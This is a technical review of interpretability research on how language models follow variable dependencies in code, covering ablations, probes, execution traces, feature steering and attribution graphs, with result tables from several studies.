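The matrix A reduces the 4,096 numbers in h to 8, and B expands those 8 back to 4,096, so the edit has rank 8. The scale s ended up very close to 1. The operation has 65,537 trained numbers, under 0.01% of the model's total. Jin and colleagues trained it on two-chain programs with up to 20 lines per chain. They also penalised changes to the model's predictions on ordinary text, and those predictions barely changed.

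The table compares exact accuracy in percent with and without the edit.

| Programs | Model | 4 lines | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chains, level order | Frozen | 57.5 | 44.5 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 15.5 |
| | Edited | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 98 | 99 |
| Two chains, interleaved | Frozen | 60 | 44 | 33 | 21.5 | 18 | 17 |
| | Edited | 99.5 | 95 | 89.5 | 82 | 85.5 | 76.5 |
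| Three chains, level order | Frozen | 48.5 | 15.5 | 8 | 8 | – | – |
| | Edited | 97 | 83.5 | 71.5 | 58 | – | – |

The rise from 15.5% to 99% on 24-line chains overstates how much better the model became at following references. A model that only learned to answer with one of the two root values would score 50%, and the same kind of edit at layer 26 scored little more, at 54.5%. The remaining improvement of more than 40 points requires the model to pick the right chain.

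The training is unlikely to have installed a new algorithm, which would have revealed little about the original model. The edit processes each position separately, so the frozen attention heads must still move all information between lines. Applying the edit only to the program's tokens kept the benefit, whereas applying it only to the query added two to four lines. The edit's effect also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. The same procedure gave saved copies of OLMo-3-7B a reach of about 1.5 lines after 21 billion tokens of pretraining, 10.2 after 84 billion and 23.7 after 336 billion.

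The edit's location matters because the relay happens in the middle layers. When Jin and colleagues moved the edit from layer 20 to layer 21, its reach fell from 20.5 lines to 5.2. Repeating the middle layers extended the reach. In a normal run, an edit trained on longer programs gave 34% exact accuracy on chains of 64 lines. Running layers 14 to 22 two extra times, with an edit trained for this, raised accuracy to 92%.

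Still, people use the unedited model. The experiment shows what the frozen layers can do after a small edit, and the detailed relay tests below mostly apply to the edited model.

### Cutting edges and removing heads

Cutting the dependency graph's edges inside the model is the most direct way to test it. For every line of a program, Jin and colleagues stopped the pointer from reading the four tokens of that line's parent, and rescaled the pointer's other attention weights to add up to 1. They did this in the layers where the relay runs and, as a control, in the layers after it. As a second control, they blocked the corresponding lines of the other chain instead. The table gives the edited Qwen3-8B's accuracy in percent with two chains, where guessing gives 50%.

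| Blocked attention | 6 lines | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the parent line, layers 14–22 | 53 | 48 | 55 |
| To the other chain's line, layers 14–22 | 99 | 93 | 90 |
| To the parent line, layers 23–29 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

So the model depends on the graph's edges in layers 14 to 22, but not from layer 23 onward. An attention map from a later layer could still show strong links to parent lines, which would match the graph without affecting the answer.

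Rescaling moves the blocked attention weight elsewhere. Jin and colleagues tested this in Ouro-1.4B, a looped model that runs the same 24 layers several times. Cutting attention to parent lines stopped the relay with or without rescaling, but rescaling changed the result for reads of lines further up. With rescaling, hiding only a line's own chain left a reach of 8.4 lines, while hiding both chains left 10.6. Hiding only one chain did more damage because the displaced attention went to the wrong chain.

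Removing attention heads gives similar evidence. Jin and colleagues picked ten heads in the edited Qwen3-8B that read the parent line and eight that read further up the chain. For each group, they also removed the same number of random heads from each layer. The table gives choice accuracy in percent on interleaved programs with two chains.

| Heads removed | 8 lines | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
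| None | 95 | 87 | 89 |
| Ten that read the parent line | 55 | 46 | 53 |
| Ten random heads | 94 | 79 | 83 |
| Eight that read further up | 79 | 68 | 65 |
| Eight random heads | 95 | 87 | 90 |

In the random controls, removing ten heads lowered the score by up to 8 points. Removing the parent-reading heads lowered it by 36 to 41 points. In Zhao and Du's name-filling task, where a plausible guess was often enough, removing the binding heads identified from attention lowered the score by only a few points.

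Jin and colleagues made 20 random draws of heads for Ouro-1.4B, since a single draw could be unrepresentative. Removing the seven heads that read furthest reduced the model's reach to 12 lines after four loops, while removing randomly drawn heads never reduced it below 22.

### One layer can cross several edges

The edited Qwen3-8B does not move information across one edge of the dependency graph per layer, although the edge cuts suggest that it would. The table follows a 16-line chain through the layers of the relay. "Furthest read" is the largest number of lines up its own chain that a line attends to, and "relay reaches" is the last line whose chain a probe can identify.

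| Layer | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest read | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Relay reaches | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 16 |

Layer 21 extends the relay by four lines at once. It can do so because attention to the parent line gives each line the names of variables further up its chain, and later heads can use these names to find the earlier lines directly. In Ouro-1.4B, blocking attention to parent lines in the second loop reduced the accuracy of reading the name four lines up from 0.29 to 0.18. The accuracy after the first loop was 0.13.

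One head in Ouro-1.4B spreads its attention over several earlier lines, unlike the doubling scheme in the previous section, where each line looks up exactly one. At every distance from one line to six, the head attends more to the current line's chain than to the other chain. The difference is 0.17 for the parent line, peaks at 0.20 three lines up, and falls to 0.08 at the sixth.

The earlier methods for scoring attention maps would give this head a misleading score. A threshold of 0.3 would discard all six links, although together they make up almost 90% of its attention. A lower threshold would keep them, but five of the six would then count as errors because the program's graph links each line only to its parent. Yet cutting attention to lines two or more steps up the chain reduced Ouro's reach after three loops from 17.8 lines to 9.4, so these longer links matter. A graph that links every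 line to all its ancestors would be a better reference for these layers.

Distractor chains can also mislead because a model can use them to rule out answers. When there are only two chains, a line that is not in one must be in the other. When Jin and colleagues hid the earlier lines of the other chain from Ouro-1.4B, it got only 34% of 24-line questions right after three loops, well below the 50% expected from guessing. With three chains, Ouro relied mainly on each line's own chain, but a six-layer transformer they trained from scratch still used the others.

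Some models do follow one edge per layer. Among the transformers trained from scratch, one with 12 layers never read beyond the parent line and advanced exactly one line per layer for seven layers. Shallower models learned to read two or three lines up. The number of edges a model follows per layer therefore seems to depend partly on how many layers it has, and can't be predicted from the program's graph alone.

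### Writing the intermediate values down

A model that writes out intermediate values needs to do much less of this tracking internally, because each value it writes shortens the remaining chain. *Physics of Language Models* points out that internal and written steps combine multiplicatively, so a model that can follow two hops internally needs half as many written steps as one that can follow only one.

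*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) compares models with and without written steps on a task that resembles tracing a reference chain. The model receives the links of a graph in which several equally long branches start from one node. Given the end of a branch, it must name the branch's first node. Without written steps, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B looked ahead at most five steps in training, and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) managed seven with a few examples in the prompt. Models trained to write out the path backwards solved 20-step paths, the longest tested, after 20 training updates.

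These depths can't be compared with reach, because Xu and colleagues counted a depth whenever accuracy was detectably above chance. They also trained each model on a single path length, so no model had easier cases to learn from. Jin and colleagues' training programs ranged from short to long, which may be why their edit could extend so much further.

For real functions, a model can write its steps as an execution trace. *CWM* (2025) introduces the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to write each executed line followed by the values of the local variables. Meta tested it on CruxEval, a set of 800 short Python functions written by a language model. The Code World Model predicted 66.6% of outputs correctly when it answered directly and 87.7% when it wrote the full trace. Reasoning in ordinary language raised accuracy to 94.3% but took 1,164 tokens on average, compared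 with 497 for the trace. In a detailed check, about 97% of the variable states in the traces were completely correct.

A trace also solves the problem loops cause when matching graphs to tokens. A line that runs ten times appears ten times in the trace, so each node of the dynamic graph has its own tokens. Edges that pointed from an earlier line of code to a later one now point backwards in the trace, so attention can follow them.

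In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) examined where such traces go wrong. In one test, sampled programs repeatedly rearranged the values of five variables with commands such as `a, b, c = b, c, a`. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 commands, although it wrote out every state. Most errors began when it lost its place in the program and miscopied the next command. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model updated the variables reliably enough to have the right final state 90% of the time after 128 commands.

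Strings caused a separate problem. The model was right every time on small test sets of programs with five nested operations on numbers, lists and other non-string types, but on only 25% of programs with five nested string operations. Rahmani attributes this to the tokenizer, which can split the same characters differently depending on the characters around them.

Accuracy also depends on how often the model writes the values. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports a similar shuffling task in which the training text printed some variables' values at intervals. Transformers' accuracy fell as the gaps between printed values grew. When every command rearranged all the variables, transformers failed unless the values appeared after each command.

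A model might write down intermediate values without using them. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested this in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to write out the steps of multiplications and a grid puzzle. They replaced one number in the steps with a random one and let the model continue. The later steps and the answer often changed as they would in a program if a variable's value were changed. In one case, changing a carry from 2 to 4 changed the product of 8493 and 7 from 59451 to 59471. The model also took shortcuts. When it multiplied by 1, it copied the other number and ignored the altered carry, even though the carry was part of the written method.

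A written trace can therefore include dependencies that the model does not use, and it can help even when it is wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines models trained on synthetic school maths problems, each with a dependency graph of its quantities. Training on clean traces substantially improved accuracy on unfamiliar problems, but a correct answer did not guarantee a valid trace.

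The same work casts doubt on earlier evidence that such models work out which quantities a question depends on. The models' solutions contained only the necessary quantities, but so did every solution they had trained on. The training questions always asked for the quantity at the end of the graph, which no other quantity depends on, so a model could produce the right steps by following the graph to its end without checking what the question asked for.

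## Reading variable values and variable roles from hidden states

When a model answers without writing out its steps, any intermediate values it works out exist only in its hidden states, the vectors at each layer and token position. Researchers usually look for them with linear probes. They run the model on many programs, save the vector h at one layer and position, and label each vector with the property they want to read, such as the value of the queried variable. They then fit a matrix W and a vector b that turn h into a prediction:

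```
prediction = softmax(W · h + b)
```

Softmax converts the scores for the possible answers into probabilities. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the model's. If the probe is accurate on programs outside its training set, the vectors contain the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

### Why a probe can mislead

A probe can find information that the model does not use, as Darade and Thorat's work on arithmetic showed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces this weakness to the probe being trained separately, on the model's vectors, after the model has learned its task. Belinkov describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property could not help with the task, yet probes still learned to predict it from the models' vectors.

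A probe can also succeed by reading something that is only correlated with the property. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), the researchers trained text classifiers that did not use a certain concept and then probed them for it. When the concept was unrelated to the classifier's task, the probe was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose as the two became correlated, although the classifier still ignored the concept. The same could happen with variables. If z gets its value from line 1 in most of a probe's training programs, the probe would score high on a vector that contains the constant on line 1 but nothing that links it to z.

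If the vectors contain the program's text, a probe with several layers might itself learn to trace the variable. Hewitt and Liang measure this risk with a control task, which Belinkov also describes. They give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) is only 5 points, so most of its success may come from memorising. Linear probes tend to have higher selectivity than more complex ones, which is one reason to prefer them.

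A low probe score does not prove that the information is absent from the hidden states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists inferring absence from a low score among the improper uses of probes. In Wu, Geiger and Millière's small model, for example, a probe for the complete program state failed even though the names and numbers were readable on their own lines.

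Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to find hypotheses and then testing them by intervention. One such test, from *Amnesic Probing* (2020), removes the part of a vector that lies along the probe's direction w:

```
h_new = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) · w
```

If the model's output gets worse, it was probably using something along w. If the output stays the same, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

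### Program states in a model that writes code

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used probes to test whether a model tracks a program's state while writing the program. They used five commands (move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put one down) from Karel, a teaching language for moving a robot around a grid, and sampled 500,000 programs of 6 to 10 commands. Each training text showed five grids before and after a program ran, followed by the program, but never the grids in between. A transformer with 350 million parameters, trained from scratch on these texts, wrote a program that fitted all five examples 92.4% of the time.

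Jin and Rinard averaged the model's hidden states over all layers for each command it wrote. They trained probes on these averages to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The probes did fairly well, but the hidden states might have contained only a list of the commands so far, with the probes computing the robot's state from that list.

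To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant, recomputed the robot's path for the same programs, and trained new probes on the same vectors. If the vectors held only a list of commands, the new meanings should have been as easy to learn as the old ones. A control task with random labels could not test this, because it would destroy the structure that a probe needs to interpret commands. The table gives the combined accuracy for the three properties, in percent.

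| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The scores fell in every case, which is evidence that the model represents something about the robot's real state. But most of each score remained after the change, so the original scores greatly overstate that evidence. The size of the effect is hard to measure. When left and right are swapped, a probe can partly recover the new path by mirroring the real one, which makes the drop too small. When all five commands are reassigned, four of them turn the robot, so its direction changes more often and may be harder to predict from any record, which could make the drop too large.

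Jin and Rinard also found weaker signs that the model represents states it has not yet reached. Two commands ahead, their best probe scored 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for assuming that the current state would not change. One command ahead, it scored 79.2%, below the 83.9% for the same assumption. They did not alter the model's vectors, so none of these results show that the model uses the states to choose its next command.

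### From recoverable to usable answers

*From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with a test that uses the model's own layers. (This is not the Chen who introduced the CAT-score.) The programs are short Python snippets, sampled from templates with random names, and their answer is always a single digit. The prompt ends with a comment such as `# The value of result is "`, and the model has to give the digit as its next token.

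The six families of programs, with 4,050 programs in each, cover passing a value along unchanged, arithmetic, branches, nested function calls, loops, and the same loops written out line by line. Chen and colleagues tested sixteen Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The models have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Most of the detailed results come from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers.

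After every layer, Chen and colleagues take the vector at the last token of the prompt and read it in two ways.

1. Probing. A linear probe chooses among the ten digits and an eleventh option, "not a single digit".
2. Context-stripped decoding. They run the model on a second prompt that contains the question but not the program. They replace the vector at its last token with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish. The question alone makes the model favour some digits, especially 1, so they subtract the logits from a run without the replacement.

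An answer is "available" at the first layer where the probe gives the right digit, and "ready" at the first layer where both methods do. The interval between the two is called "brewing". If the probe is first right at layer 4, and both methods are first right at layer 15, the answer brews for 11 layers. The average in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was 10.7 layers, or 38% of the model's depth. Across the sixteen models, it ranged from 24% to 42%.

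Moving a vector into another prompt could disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the answer, so Chen and colleagues also left the program in place and blocked attention from the question to the program after a given layer. Accuracy changed with depth in nearly the same way in both experiments, with a correlation of 0.978. Readiness is therefore best understood as the depth from which the model can finish computing the answer without reading the program again.

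The gap of 10.7 layers probably overstates the delay between the model computing an answer and being able to use it. Readiness requires the probe to be correct too, so the gap can never be negative, even though the probe was first or tied in only 74.2% of cases. Lucky guesses can also lengthen the gap, because it is counted from the first correct layer and the probes have 28 chances to be correct. Requiring three correct layers in a row left the average at around ten layers, but this doesn't rule out lucky guesses, because neighbouring layers contain similar vectors and a guess can stay correct across several of them.

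The early probe results are also suspicious. Across the sixteen models, the answer became available after an average of 10% of the layers when the program passed a value along unchanged, and 19% when it did arithmetic. Two or three layers are hardly enough to follow a value through several function calls. When the program only passes a value along, the answer is already written in the code, so the probe may be detecting a digit that the model has read but not yet identified as the answer. Chen and colleagues' checks on the probes dealt with training and sampling error, so they would not reveal this problem.

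### Four ways a run can end

Chen and colleagues sort the runs into four outcomes:

- Resolved: the answer becomes ready and the model outputs it.
- Overprocessed: the answer becomes ready, but the model outputs something else.
- Misresolved: the answer never becomes ready, and context-stripped decoding settles on one wrong digit in the last quarter of the layers.
- Unresolved: the answer never becomes ready, and no digit stands out in those layers.

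The table gives the percentages for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. It leaves out programs for which the probe never found the right digit, which make up 0.1% to 5.9% of each family.

| Programs | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value passed along unchanged | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Arithmetic | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |
| Branches | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
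| Nested function calls | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
| Loops | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| Unrolled loops | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |

Arithmetic and function calls have similar shares of resolved runs but tend to fail differently, and the difference grows as the programs get harder. Going from two arithmetic steps to four cut the resolved share from 42.6% to 12.6% and raised the overprocessed share from 25.4% to 47.5%. Going from one level of function calls to three cut the resolved share from 61.1% to 2.5% and raised the unresolved share from 19.1% to 57.4%. Both changes lengthen the path through the dependency graph, so path length could predict that accuracy would fall, but not at which stage the model would fail.

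The outcomes do not perfectly match right and wrong answers. Of the 8,255 runs in which the answer never became ready, 17.7% still ended with the right digit, compared with 10% for random guessing. Of the runs in which the value was only passed along, 41.1% ended with the right digit, excluding runs where the probe never found the digit. In such cases the model may rely on reading the program late, which context-stripped decoding prevents.

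To test whether the outcomes reflect real differences, Chen and colleagues intervened in the runs. For overprocessed runs, they took the vector from the layer where the answer became ready and mixed it into the vector two layers later, at a weight of 30%. This restored the right answer in 47.8% of cases on average. For unresolved runs, they mixed the vector from the first layer where the probe was right into one of the last layers, which corrected 22% to 38% of the runs. Runs that were already correct mostly stayed correct, although in arithmetic the first procedure made 40% of them wrong. Some of the corrections could be luck, because there are only ten digits to choose from and Chen and colleagues do not report mixing in a vector from an unrelated program for comparison.

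They also moved vectors into the prompt `# The value of x is "` and let the model choose any token. The model gave the right digit in 3% to 18% of cases with vectors from layers before readiness, and in 20% to 44% with vectors from the layer of readiness. This rise was expected because the new prompt is almost the same as the one that defines readiness. It is more surprising that over half of the supposedly ready vectors failed after such a small change of prompt.

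### Loops and their unrolled versions

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska found that unrolling loops lowered accuracy more than any other rewriting they tried. To learn where inside the model this drop arises, Chen and colleagues compared pairs of programs like these.

```
def run(count, x, y):
    for k in range(count):
        x, y = y, x + 1
    return x

answer = run(4, 2, 6)
```

```
def run():
    x, y = 2, 6
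    x, y = y, x + 1
    x, y = y, x + 1
    x, y = y, x + 1
    x, y = y, x + 1
    return x

answer = run()
```

In both programs, the pair (x, y) starts at (2, 6) and becomes (6, 3), (3, 7), (7, 4) and (4, 8), so the answer is 4. If x₄ is the value of x after the fourth update, the dynamic graph contains the same path in both cases:

```
x₄ → y₃ → x₂ → y₁ → x₀ = 2
```

The updates that set y₁ and y₃ each add 1, which gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The starting value of y is a distractor in both versions. The loop version has extra nodes for its arguments and its counter, but the updates and their order are the same.

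Qwen2.5-Coder-7B resolved 35.5% of the loops but only 28.0% of the unrolled versions, even though unrolling might seem to make the task easier for a left-to-right model. In the unrolled version, each update has its own line, so the model can store each intermediate result at a different position, whereas in the loop a single line stands for all four updates.

The probe found the answer at similar depths in loops and unrolled programs, but the answer then became ready in 66.6% of the loops and 54.7% of the unrolled programs. These figures add the resolved and overprocessed shares in the table. Once the answer was ready, the model output it about equally often, in 53% and 51% of cases. The model therefore did worse on unrolled programs mostly because the answer became ready less often.

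Chen and colleagues then looked for the components responsible, using 107 pairs that update two variables at once, as in the example. The two runs stayed close through layer 21. After that, the loop run increasingly favoured the right digit, and by layer 26 its logit for that digit was 2.76 higher than the unrolled run's. For 70 pairs in which the unrolled version had given a wrong answer, they copied the outputs of selected components from the loop run into the unrolled run.

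| Copied into the unrolled run | Share of the logit gap closed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs at layers 25 and 26 | 82.6% | 18.6% |
| MLP output at layer 26 | 59.8% | 1.4% |
| Attention output at layer 26 | 10.9% | 0% |
| MLP output at layer 26 from an unrelated program | 29.5% | 0% |

The late MLP blocks clearly contribute to the difference. But an unrelated program's MLP output closed half as much of the gap as the matching program's did at the same layer, so part of the effect is not specific to the computation. The 18.6% comes from copying two layers, a test that had no unrelated-program control, and more than four-fifths of the wrong answers remained wrong. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to this model and this type of loop.

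A graph of the executed computation cannot by itself explain why the model handles the two forms differently, because the relevant path is the same in both. The explanation has to involve how the program is written. The position of the starting values may matter. In the example, they appear in the line just before the question in the loop version, but near the top in the unrolled version. The model may also fail to track its position among identical lines, much as Rahmani's Code World Model did in long lists of commands. Or its training data may have contained many more loops than unrolled ones. The experiments do not separate these possibilities.

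### Labelling what a variable is for

A model might also represent a variable's role in a program, separately from its current value. Suppose a loop contains `i = i + 1` and `total = total + n`. In the dependency graph, both `i` and `total` depend on their own earlier values, but `i` goes through a predictable sequence, while `total` accumulates whatever values `n` takes. Jorma Sajaniemi, who studied the psychology of programming, called `i` a stepper and `total` a gatherer, and described nine other roles.

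Vasson and colleagues wrote rules that recognise all eleven roles in code property graphs, and applied them to public GitHub code in five languages. The rule for a most-wanted holder, for example, matches code that compares the current value with a candidate to decide whether to replace it. The rules assigned at least one role to 1.74 million of 3.53 million variables. The last column of the table gives the F1 score of the automatic labels against a human's labels on a sample of 660 variables.

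| Role | What the variable does | Variables | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Keeps its first value | 1,299,987 | 70 |
| Temporary | Holds data briefly | 254,441 | 69 |
| Container | Stores elements that can be added or removed | 88,712 | 77 |
| Walker | Traverses a data structure | 41,686 | 88 |
| Stepper | Goes through predictable values | 37,006 | 72 |
| Most-recent holder | Holds the latest value encountered | 10,834 | 55 |
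| One-way flag | Changes at most once between two values | 7,197 | 89 |
| Gatherer | Accumulates individual values | 4,794 | 80 |
| Most-wanted holder | Holds the best value so far | 1,499 | 95 |
| Organizer | Only reorders its elements | 747 | 87 |
| Follower | Takes its values from another changing variable | 724 | 86 |

The rules label some roles well and others poorly. Overall, 85.5% of the roles they assigned in the sample matched the human's labels, but they found only 67.8% of the roles the human identified. Some variables labeled as lacking a role therefore have it, which limits how well any probe can appear to perform.

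### Probe scores, new names and edited roles

Vasson and colleagues trained linear probes on five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They paired each variable that had a role with a similar one that did not, in the same language and with the same kind of declaration. They inserted another mention of the variable after the statement, such as `print(total)`, and probed the vector at that mention, so that the model had already processed the whole statement.

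A probe's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen variable with the role higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes averaged 0.906 to 0.913 across the five models and beat classifiers that used only the variable's name or the text of the code. For some roles, the margin over the text classifier was small. For most-wanted holders, the probes had an average precision of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the text classifier and 0.5 for guessing. Results also varied by language, with an AUROC for steppers of 0.972 in Python but 0.682 in JavaScript.

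Names explain little of the probes' success. When Vasson and colleagues gave the variables in each pair neutral names, the probes' AUROC fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to between 0.878 and 0.887. The AUROC of the classifier that used only names fell from 0.602 to 0.492, which is no better than guessing. The test left comments and the names of other variables unchanged, so the probes could still have used those.

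The harder test changed a variable's role but left most of the code alone. For instance, replacing `total += result` with `total = result` turns a gatherer into a most-recent holder. After language models checked the edits, 1,698 pairs of original and edited code remained. The probes scored the original above the edited version in 81.3% to 87.7% of pairs, compared with 75.0% for the text-based classifier.

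The probes did much worse at classifying whether the edited variable still had its old role, labeling 68% to 71% of the edited cases as still having it. This is compatible with the ranking result, because a probe that gives the original a score of 0.9 and the edited version 0.7 ranks them correctly, but with a threshold of 0.5 it classifies both as having the role. Vasson and colleagues had set the thresholds on ordinary pairs of different variables, which usually differ by more than a single edit.

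So the vectors respond to what the variable does, but the probes also rely heavily on the code that normally surrounds a role. Despite its high AUROC, such a probe would usually fail to detect that a change to a program had broken an accumulator.

Vasson and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Features often have a readable meaning. The best single feature for a role had an average AUROC of only 0.722 to 0.782, while a probe on 64 features reached 0.853 to 0.878, so a role is usually spread over many features. The autoencoders also lose some information about roles. Probes on the vectors they rebuilt from all their features were 4.0 to 12.3 points less accurate at ranking the edited pairs than probes on the original vectors.

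### Changing roles in code that models write

If a feature controls a variable's role, changing the feature while a model writes code should change the role in the resulting program. Vasson and colleagues tested this on 121 short Python tasks with Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B. To suppress a role, they edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the feature's direction. To induce a role, they added the direction to the residual stream at every token the model generated. They then ran their labelling rules and the tasks' tests on the new programs.

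The table shows what happened when the researchers suppressed a role that the model's original program contained. Tasks can count more than once because the researchers tested several features on them.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 91 | 109 | 187 |
| Role disappeared | 41 | 72 | 131 |
| Role disappeared and the new program passed | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| Role disappeared and both programs passed | 0 | 3 | 13 |

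Suppressing a selected feature often removed the role, but the resulting program nearly always failed its tests. A model that produces broken code will also lose its loops and accumulators, so a missing role is weak evidence that the feature controlled it. For most-wanted holders in Gemma 2 2B, suppressing the selected feature removed the role every time, but so did suppressing one of the random comparison features. Role changes in programs that passed their tests were only 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points more common with selected features than with random ones, and the uncertainty intervals all included zero.

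Adding a feature was less effective. Among the features selected for closer study in Gemma 2 2B, it induced the missing role in at most 19% of cases. In one of the more striking successes, a function that had only returned 0 became a working search for the most common item. But in another case, a correct program that checked whether one string contained another began checking whether the two were equal, and failed two of its three tests.

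In a separate experiment, Vasson and colleagues used practice tasks to choose the strength of the addition, allowing correctness to fall by at most five percentage points. The best strength was zero in ten of eleven combinations of model and role.

These results may partly reflect the models' limited coding ability. Without any intervention, they passed 33, 14 and 67 of the 121 tasks, so there were few working programs in which a role could change without breaking the code. A stronger model would allow a fairer test of whether roles can be controlled.

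## Attribution graphs for code that a model writes

Suppressing or adding a feature while a model writes code can show what the feature affects, but not what made it active. An attribution graph traces both. It starts from one token that the model is about to output and works back through the features that contributed to it, to the prompt's tokens. Researchers at Anthropic developed the method on ordinary text. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used it to look for errors in code that a model writes.

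### From a prompt to a graph

A transformer's output is hard to divide into separate contributions because its MLP blocks and attention weights respond nonlinearly to their inputs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gets around this in five steps.

1. Replace the MLP blocks. They train a transcoder, a network that imitates the blocks with a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once.
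2. Correct the imitation. For the chosen prompt, they measure the difference between each block's real output and the transcoder's version, and add it back as a constant.
3. Fix the attention. They record the attention weights from a normal run and hold them at those values, along with the factors that the model uses to rescale its vectors.
4. Compute how much each active feature or token contributes to each later feature and to the output.
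5. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

Without the correction in step 2, their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original model in about half of cases. The correction guarantees that the two agree on the chosen prompt, so this agreement isn't evidence that the features explain the output.

After step 3, everything between two features is linear, and the edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

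```
edge(s → t) = a[s] · ( v_in[t]ᵀ · J · v_out[s] )
```

Here a[s] is how active the source is, v_out[s] is the direction it writes to the residual stream, and v_in[t] is the direction the target reads. The matrix J describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention heads carry a vector from the source to the target. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, apart from constant terms. If a feature has three incoming edges of 2.0, 0.7 and −0.5, its input is 2.2, and it is active if this exceeds its threshold.

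Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. In one example, the default setting left 55 nodes.

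### Error nodes

The corrections from step 2 appear in the graph as error nodes. For one layer and one token position,

```
error = real MLP output − transcoder's output
```

An error node can contribute to later features, but no edges lead into it, so tracing back from the output stops there. For example, when a model writes the variable `high`, the trace might end at an error node on the line that defines `high`. The model may well have used that definition, but the graph cannot show what information the model took from it.

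Two scores measure how serious these errors are. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt's tokens to the output entirely through features. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors. On one prompt that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, their transcoder, whose features can write to every later layer, scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. Separate transcoders for each layer, the design that He and colleagues use, scored 0.37 and 0.78.

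Later designs have improved these scores gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a transcoder that can distribute its 360 active features per token freely among the layers. This raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008 compared with fixing the number of features for each layer. Another design came second on replacement, even though it approximated the MLP blocks least accurately, because its 452 active features per token provided more paths. A higher score can therefore partly reflect a larger graph.

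A graph without errors could still be wrong about the mechanism, because a transcoder can produce the right output in a different way from the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by removing features from the real model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later.

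### Two graphs of one line of code

The following binary search, adapted from He and colleagues' example, finds a target in a sorted list or the place where it belongs.

```
1   def search_insert(nums, target):
2       low = 0
3       high = len(nums) - 1
4       while low <= high:
5           mid = (low + high) // 2
6           if nums[mid] == target:
7               return mid
8           elif nums[mid] < target:
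9               low = mid + 1
            else:
10              high = mid - 1
11      return low
```

In the dependency graph, line 5 has four data dependences, because the value of `low` can come from line 2 or 9 and the value of `high` from line 3 or 10. Line 5 is also control dependent on the test in line 4. An attribution graph for the same line is different in almost every way.

| | Dependency graph | Attribution graph |
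|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Variables or statements | Tokens, features, errors and candidate outputs |
| Edges | One statement uses a value another set, or decides whether it runs | One node adds to or subtracts from another's input |
| Direction | From a value to what it depends on | From a contribution to what it affects |
| Describes | The program | One output of a model on one prompt |

To compare the attribution graph with the dependency graph, we first have to choose a token. Suppose the model has written `mid = (low +` and is about to write `high`. The attribution graph matches the dependency edge from line 5 to line 3 only if some features near the end of line 3 represent `high` as the upper limit of the search and a strong path leads from them to the output `high`. Changing line 3 should then change those features and, through them, the output.

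A model could write `high` correctly without such a path. It could copy the name from line 4, which uses both variables but sets neither, or complete a formula common in binary searches. Renaming `high` to `right` on lines 3 and 4 would reveal whether the model relied only on the familiar formula, because it would then still write `high`. Researchers would need the paths in the attribution graph, and interventions on them, to tell whether the model copied the name from line 4 or used the definition on line 3.

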